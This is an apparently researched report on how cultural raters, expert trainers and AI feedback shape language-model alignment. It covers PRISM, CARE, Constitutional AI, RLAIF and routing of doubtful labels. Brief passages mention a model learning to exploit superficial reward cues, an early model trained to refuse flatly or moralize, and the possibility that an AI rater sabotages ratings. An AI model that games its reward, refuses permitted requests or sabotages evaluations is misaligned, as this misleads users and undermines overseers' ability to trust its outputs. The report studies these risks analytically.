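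One of the eight datasets, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), was an early attempt to collect feedback on subjects that divide cultures. It used ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. Participants rated models' answers without any guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see whose preferences they are training on, which most datasets don't allow.

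PRISM is less useful for comparing cultures. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) write in *PLURAL* that PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but more than 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. Each person also rated their own conversations, so if Mexican participants gave lower ratings than British ones, they might have had stricter standards or talked about harder subjects.

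### Do people from the same country agree?

Local people disagree too, especially about values. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter meant to catch answers that are unsafe or that conflict with widely held Arab norms. One example is an answer that calls frog meat safe to eat and a delicacy, which conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Three bilingual raters scored 1,448 answers to sensitive questions on a five-point scale, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.64. Some of the largest disagreements came from debatable subjects, and others from raters' discomfort with factual answers about sensitive matters. A rater who marks down an uncomfortable but true answer may be reporting a local norm accurately, but a model trained on that score could learn to avoid the facts.

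Agreement also varies between communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had representatives of five African communities rate AI-generated stories about their cultures. Agreement was 0.81 among Hausa raters and 0.33 among Xichangana raters. The low figure is partly a statistical effect, because the Xichangana raters thought nearly all the stories were poor and differed only on how poor. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), native speakers of English, French and Chinese judged whether cultural details in stories were relevant to their own context. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38.

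Researchers nevertheless sometimes rely on a single local person. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used one native speaker in each of seven countries to check its automatic grading. If 30% of people in a country would object to an answer, the chance that no randomly chosen rater would object is 70% with one rater, 17% with five, and about 3% with ten. The real risk is probably higher because trainers are not a random sample. Students who speak good English and work online may agree with one another but not with older people in their country.

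A native speaker's knowledge is also uneven. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers which questions about their own culture they could answer without looking anything up. They could answer 87–100% of those about social norms and everyday common sense. On proverbs, slang and other aspects of language, Chinese speakers could answer 56%, Arabic speakers 20% and Japanese speakers 23%. For Chinese and Arabic, web searches gave poor results on social norms and much better ones on language. A company could therefore use local trainers mainly for unwritten rules and have them consult reference works for the rest.

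### Does local feedback make models better?

The Aya project, run by the Canadian AI company Cohere, gave an early reason to involve native speakers. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), paid speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, supplied prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They labeled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognize it, or "local" if recognizing it required knowledge of a culture or its history. A trainer from another country might mistake an insult that refers to a massacre for an ordinary place name, and translating English safety data would not produce such an example.

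*CARE* tested whether native speakers' preferences improve a model. Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, some from existing datasets and some written by native speakers studying abroad. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators ranked answers from nine models and rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and used the pairs to train models with direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4o then graded the trained models' answers to 150 new questions per culture. Its grades correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

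| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arab, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, though most gains were under half a point. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps only when a model already knows something about the culture, because it can't supply missing facts. Mistral's results fit that explanation, but Llama's fit less well, since Llama started almost as low as Mistral on Chinese culture and gained more than any other model.

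Training on *CARE* usually beat training on general preference data, even when the general dataset was far larger. On Chinese questions, its average lead over UltraFeedback, a translated general dataset, was about 0.4 points. On Arab questions the lead was only about 0.1, and Llama did no better with *CARE*. The datasets differed in their questions as well as their judges, so *CARE* might have won because its questions were about culture, not because of who rated the answers. To find out what local judgment adds, researchers would have to train one model on native speakers' ratings and another on outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

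*CARE* also reflects the tastes of very few people, since two annotators supplied most of the judgments for the whole Arab world. A second set of annotators agreed closely with the first, but they were rating answers from both strong and weak models, many of them to factual questions, which are easier to agree on than the contested subjects in *FanarGuard*.

Surveys can represent more people. Agarwal and colleagues started with answers to an international values survey from 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned those answers into about 500,000 preference pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate model for each of five countries. In India and Japan, local evaluators judged these models' answers more typical of national values than the original model's about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance. The researchers had selected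 the questions on which the trained and original models differed most, so the differences would be harder to notice in ordinary use. The trained models also differed from each other much less than the countries did, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries.

The reward model is one weakness. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. A reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The best system, a general language model acting as a judge, averaged 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model averaged 73.0%. The models did best on safety and worst on values.

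Many reward models relied on superficial features, such as the language of an answer or an explicit mention of the culture. A model trained with such rewards could begin an answer with "In Egyptian culture…" and then give the wrong advice. CARB's questions on values come from the World Values Survey, so a high score on them may show only that a reward model can identify majority opinion.

### Can a model replace local raters?

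Models are reasonable substitutes for human graders when a question has a definite answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models graded answers to riddles from many communities and agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. But chance-corrected agreement varied by language, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Catalan. The models also rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, though a local person might recognize such answers at once.

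Predicting what people find harmful is harder. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to predict which quadrants would consider an item unsafe, and prompted two others to act as raters from each quadrant. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, none of the models reliably did better than a program that always answered "unsafe". All four were small or inexpensive, so a stronger model might do better, but these results don't support replacing local raters.

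Models may still help decide what local people should review. One of the trained models achieved an F1 score of 0.72 at distinguishing culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive with the share of sensitive items that are flagged. Half the items were sensitive, so flagging everything would have scored about 0.67. The model would therefore save local raters only a little work.

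*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested larger models against 60 crowdworkers, five in each of 12 countries. The crowdworkers read short conversations and decided whether the AI had shown a fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The majority verdict was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. Some of that variation may come from the conversations, since Claude wrote a different version for each country. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their judge, matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. All the judge models tended to give similar verdicts for every country. They did best where local people agreed with one another, so they were least reliable on disputed cases, where a company most needs advice.

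Leaving out the country can also change what a test measures. In *CuBEs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries tested. The scenarios without a country focused on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while some that named a country raised religion or the legacy of colonialism. Each average without a country rests on only nine conversations, and Gemini both played the user and graded the result. Even so, the gap is large enough that a test without a country is a poor guide to how a model behaves abroad.

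Model judges can also be far too generous. They scored the Xichangana stories 35–45 points higher than the community's own representatives did, so a developer who trusted those scores would have thought the stories were acceptable. Checking a judge against people elsewhere wouldn't reveal the problem. As *Jury Duty* (2026) points out, agreement with human raters doesn't establish whose judgment a model approximates, and any cultural bias in the judge can pass into the next model trained on its ratings. Comparing several judges isn't enough either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement among model judges on cultural sensitivity.

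### Should a model always follow local norms?

Even with an accurate account of local opinion, a company still has to decide what its model should do. Another post in the study by Saakyan and colleagues praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that emphasize survival. If a company removed anything that any one group found harmful, it would delete this post, but also the one criticizing the Catholic Church. If it deferred to each region instead, it would leave the attack on gay people online in the places where they may have the least support.

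The same conflict arises in *FanarGuard*. Its sensitive subjects include gender roles, minorities, sexuality and blasphemy, and it measures answers against norms that are widely recognized in Arab societies, without modeling differences within those societies. An answer that helps a woman refuse a marriage could get a low score for cultural alignment even if it is the safest advice for her. Fatehkia and colleagues at least score harmlessness separately, so a developer can see when the two scores conflict and choose which to prioritize.

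*PLURAL* makes the choice even clearer. If a survey respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the researchers' program wrote answers defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left the decision about using such data to others. Training moved the models closer to their target countries on most values but hardly changed their position on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. Whether that is a failure or a relief depends on whether one cares more about faithful representation or equal rights.

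A serious argument for deferring to local norms is that a company in California has no obvious authority over how Egyptians should live, and what it calls a universal principle may only be an American habit. But a country's women and religious minorities are local people too, and a "local norm" is often what the majority or the powerful prefer.

The case for deferring to a custom depends on whom it harms. Following Egyptian table manners does a guest no harm, so a model can recommend them by default. When a custom restricts someone's rights, the model can describe the custom and warn of the likely consequences of breaking it without endorsing it. Rao and colleagues suggest letting users state their own values instead of having the model impose norms on them. This works well for decisions about a user's own life, but it can't justify helping a father stop his adult daughter from working.

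### Recruiting and reviewing across cultures

Trainers need local knowledge as well as professional knowledge. Suppose a woman in Cairo with diabetes asks whether she can fast during Ramadan. A specialist from Toronto can explain the danger of low blood sugar but may not know which exemptions her religion allows or how her family might react. An Egyptian teacher may know both but miss a dangerous dose of insulin. A doctor who practices in Egypt could check the whole answer, but would still offer only one person's views. Even HealthBench had only about four physicians per country, if each had practiced in just one country.

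Companies should balance the trainers they recruit by cultural region as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues recommend classifying people by where they were born or have lived longest, because recent immigrants may not yet share local norms and people with several nationalities may report whichever one pays best. Trainers from different regions should also rate the same answers, to avoid PRISM's problem of comparing people who had different conversations.

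The answers people judge need to differ in ways that matter to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that a model's usual answers to a question were too similar for developers to learn people's varied preferences. The study therefore generated more varied answers and had at least ten people judge the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Ten raters from one country would usually be enough to reveal a sizable minority view there, but if they were spread across five countries, there would be only two from each.

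Reviewers should judge separately whether the model describes a custom correctly, whether most local people would find the answer acceptable, and whether following it could hurt anyone. Local trainers are best placed to judge the first two. Judging harm also requires a subject expert and, where possible, someone from the group that could be hurt.

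## Can AI feedback replace expert trainers?

Checking one answer about fasting with diabetes could require a doctor, a local trainer and someone from the group at risk. A language model can check the same answer in seconds for very little money. Developers already use AI feedback for much of their training data, but most experiments compare it with feedback from crowdworkers, so they can't show whether a model could replace the doctor.

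### How principles become training data

When a model gives the feedback, people still write the principles or criteria, which the model applies to far more answers than people could read. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described an early version of this method in 2022.

1. A model trained only to be helpful recommends an app for the job.
2. Researchers ask the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its reply. It writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might break the law.
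3. They ask it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hack. The model goes through several rounds of criticism and rewriting, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the rewritten replies.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each of many harmful prompts. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as preferring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gives to A and B become the label.
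6. The labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

Labeling reply A 70% and reply B 30% records how strongly A is preferred, which a simple choice between them would not. When the judging model wrote out its reasoning first, it gave one reply a probability near 100% in every comparison, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

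People still did much of the labeling. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. But the comparison favored AI feedback. When Anthropic collected the human judgments, crowdworkers often rewarded flat refusals, so the model trained on those judgments learned to refuse. Anthropic then told the people testing the models to prefer replies that explained their objections, which counted against that model. This also points to an advantage of AI feedback, because developers who change their minds can rewrite a few principles and have a model label everything again.

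The model's criticisms of its own replies were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. Too much training made the model preachy. Asked whether white people are superior, it rejected the idea at length, then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Anthropic's researchers had chosen the principles ad hoc, and they recommended that a wider group of people revise them.

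### What developers disclose in 2026

Lambert describes how AI feedback spread from preference labels to evaluation and then to rubric-based rewards. Companies now say which kinds of feedback they use but seldom give the proportions. OpenAI turns physicians' comments into criteria that models apply. For the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments, Anthropic had Claude write training material, guided by a human-written constitution. OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF* reports that Anthropic's 2026 constitution update and its system card for the older Claude 4 describe a mixture of human feedback and Constitutional AI. This is weak support because OpenTrain AI has a commercial interest in human labeling.

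Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human input helps train AI raters and that human judgments are used to evaluate them. Developers of open models tend to be more specific. For example, the developers of OLMo 3 describe preference pairs that no trainer had judged.

### Do AI labels match human labels?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the first careful comparison of human and AI feedback. They trained one set of models on existing human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2, then a leading Google model. The order of the answers in the prompt tended to affect PaLM 2's preferences, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then judged the trained models' answers.

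| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. AI feedback did clearly better on harmlessness, where the starting model had scored 64%. However, the human labels for that task came from Anthropic's early crowdworker data, which may again have put human feedback at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

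These results show that a model could match crowdworkers on everyday tasks. Human judgment helped much more in Liu and colleagues' work on Skywork-Reward-V2, which used more careful trainers. Filtering preference pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Many public preference pairs already have labels from a model, so labels from a second model may add little.

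The Skywork team then used the human labels to guide much cheaper AI labeling. Whenever the reward model got a human-labeled pair wrong, the software retrieved similar unlabeled pairs. Language models labeled these, with human judgments of comparable cases as examples. This added another 0.9 points in the first round. After eight rounds, the team filtered the rest automatically and kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. The final stage used no new human labels, so any mistake in the trainers' standard could spread to millions of pairs.

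Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues found that it brought no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) got better results by correcting for the AI judge's bias than by pooling the labels uncorrected.

### Can models recognize good teaching?

Models do worse when the better answer depends on professional judgment. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 337 pairs of tutors' replies to students who had made a mistake. The models picked the reply that people preferred 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Combining the models raised this to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the models' choices were too unreliable for large-scale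 labeling.

All three models are old, and current ones may do much better. The newer tutoring experiments by Petukhova's group used GPT-5 to write replies and find factual errors, not to choose the reply a teacher would prefer. The 337 pairs were also hard to judge, because the researchers concentrated on replies with similar quality scores. The judges were four graduates in computer science or language technology, not teachers. The result is therefore evidence that older models disagreed with careful lay judges about teaching, but it does not show how far either would agree with a teacher.

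In discussion, the four judges also agreed to put factual accuracy first, then identifying the student's mistake, then guiding the student step by step. A language model rewrote tutors' replies to make them better or worse on one of these qualities at a time. Petukhova and Kochmar trained a very small reward model on the resulting pairs, and it matched people's preferences 69% of the time. Adding pairs ranked by earlier human scores raised this to 74%. Clear priorities were apparently more useful than a large model's general judgment of what makes a good reply. Teachers could supply better priorities, and a model could still write the examples.

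### Sending only the hard cases to people

If models can label most answers well, developers could save experts for the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every preference pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. A label was more likely to be wrong if the reward model's scores contradicted it or only weakly supported it. People relabeled some of these doubtful pairs, and the researchers repeated the process with a new reward model.

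The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the reference labels. The gains per 1,000 labels are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Data | Human labels used | Accuracy of GPT-4o alone | Accuracy with targeted labels | Gain per 1,000 targeted labels | Gain per 1,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 9,700 (6%) | 74.7% | 89.6% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |
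| Summaries | about 6,500 (7%) | 78.8% | 88.0% | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

A reduction this large would make it more practical for a company to use expert labelers. At 30 pairs an hour, a physician would need more than 5,000 hours to label all 161,000 conversation pairs, but about 320 hours for the targeted ones.

The figures probably overstate how well the method works. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. Before starting, they had a reward model reverse 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels that it classified as mistaken. The reference labels therefore partly reflected a reward model's output, which another reward model may learn more easily than a physician's judgments.

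Jain and colleagues tested routing with new human judgments. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and assessed 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, making 50 attempts at each. They measured its confidence as the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of crowdworkers.

The fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of them, and the crowdworkers were right on 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for every nine sentences sent to people. When the crowdworkers could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its conclusion, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, or about one more correct verdict for every four sentences sent to them. The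 researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

Experts could have done better on the 280 sentences, but about 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were in high-confidence sentences that were not routed for review. Even perfect experts would therefore have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

A larger project, which Jain also led, found routing much less reliable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and attempts at deception. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and groups of three raters on 62.5%. Claude and the raters were often right about different items, so picking whichever was right each time would have given 78.0%. But across 260 combinations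 of data and method, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better source for every item.

Routing fails when a model's confidence doesn't indicate where it is wrong. Jain's fact-checker handled one kind of task, and its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Shi and colleagues covered many tasks and deliberately chose ones that were hard for models. Their raters were again lay people, so specialists might have offered more corrections, but the router would still have had to identify which cases to send them.

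### Errors that models share

A model that judges responses by written criteria can repeatedly miss errors the criteria don't cover. For example, a principle that favors polite and friendly replies doesn't cover whether a cold bath is bad advice for a feverish child. The model may have learned that it is during pre-training, but if it didn't, it will approve the advice every time. A crowd of human trainers might make the same mistake, though at least one of them may have heard a doctor warn against it.

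Routing can hide such an error. If GPT-4o always preferred answers that recommended a cold bath, a reward model trained on its labels would learn that preference as normal. The wrong labels favoring the bath would then look safe, and the few against it would look doubtful.

Asking another model helps less than asking a person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models. To see what this means, suppose that every judge is wrong on 35% of items. When one model is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is:

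0.35 + 0.60 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.74

With a correlation of 0.41, the chance is 0.62. The second model would therefore catch about 26 of every 100 errors, while a group of lay raters would catch about 38. The two models came from different companies. A judge from the same family as the model in training could share even more of its errors, though Shi and colleagues didn't test that.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper kind of routing, which sends doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. The stronger model may well be more accurate, but it can't be relied on to catch errors that both models make.

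Developers can look for errors that models share by having experts check a random sample of the labels the models assigned with high confidence. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A rarer error, such as a dangerous dose that comes up once in 10,000 answers, would need a targeted search by someone who knows to look for it.

### When trainers use AI themselves

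Human feedback is a useful check on a model only if the people giving it form their own judgments. The retail specialist who turned to chatbots as deadlines shrank is only one case, but short deadlines and payment by the task give other trainers the same incentive.

Experiments in which people openly received AI help suggest that trainers who use AI would correct fewer of its mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of those items. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for unaided groups and 61.7% for groups with suggestions, because the latter did better on the items that Sonnet got right. A company that monitored only overall accuracy would miss the loss of nearly half the corrections it was paying for. The study didn't randomly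 assign people to the two conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

How much a fact-checker helps raters depends on what they see of its work. Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw only its evidence did better when it was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict often accepted its mistakes. After the raters had gained more practice, the evidence alone no longer helped, and seeing all three made them less accurate than working alone.

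Secret use of AI by trainers is worse than approved use because developers can't account for it. If a trainer passes off a chatbot's opinion as their own, developers may mistake it for independent human agreement with their AI judge and rely on the judge more. If a trainer has a chatbot write a demonstration, the company pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself. Banning AI would also have drawbacks, since Liu and colleagues' trainers did their best work with search engines and AI models available. A sensible rule would let trainers look things up but require them to record their own verdict before seeing a model's and to say which tools they used.

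### What remains for experts

Models now do most of the repetitive work that developers once gave to trainers. They write first drafts, compare ordinary answers, apply criteria to thousands of replies and produce variations on a fault that a person has identified. They have also taken over some of the rubric writing, especially when an expert supplies a good answer to start from.

Experts still decide what a good answer in their field must contain, notice when the criteria have missed something, and provide the judgments developers use to test AI raters. A company can't tell whether an AI rater is ready to replace its physician raters without having physicians judge some of the same answers. This takes far fewer hours than labeling a whole dataset, but developers need to repeat it when the model being rated, the AI rater or the medical advice changes.

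Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. An AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, and human values change in ways that a model can't determine without asking people. Neither reason favors experts in particular. A physician has no special authority over how much risk a patient should accept, and Saakyan and colleagues found that models are still unreliable substitutes for raters from other cultures. Some of the money that AI feedback saves on routine labeling would be well spent on feedback from the people the answers affect.
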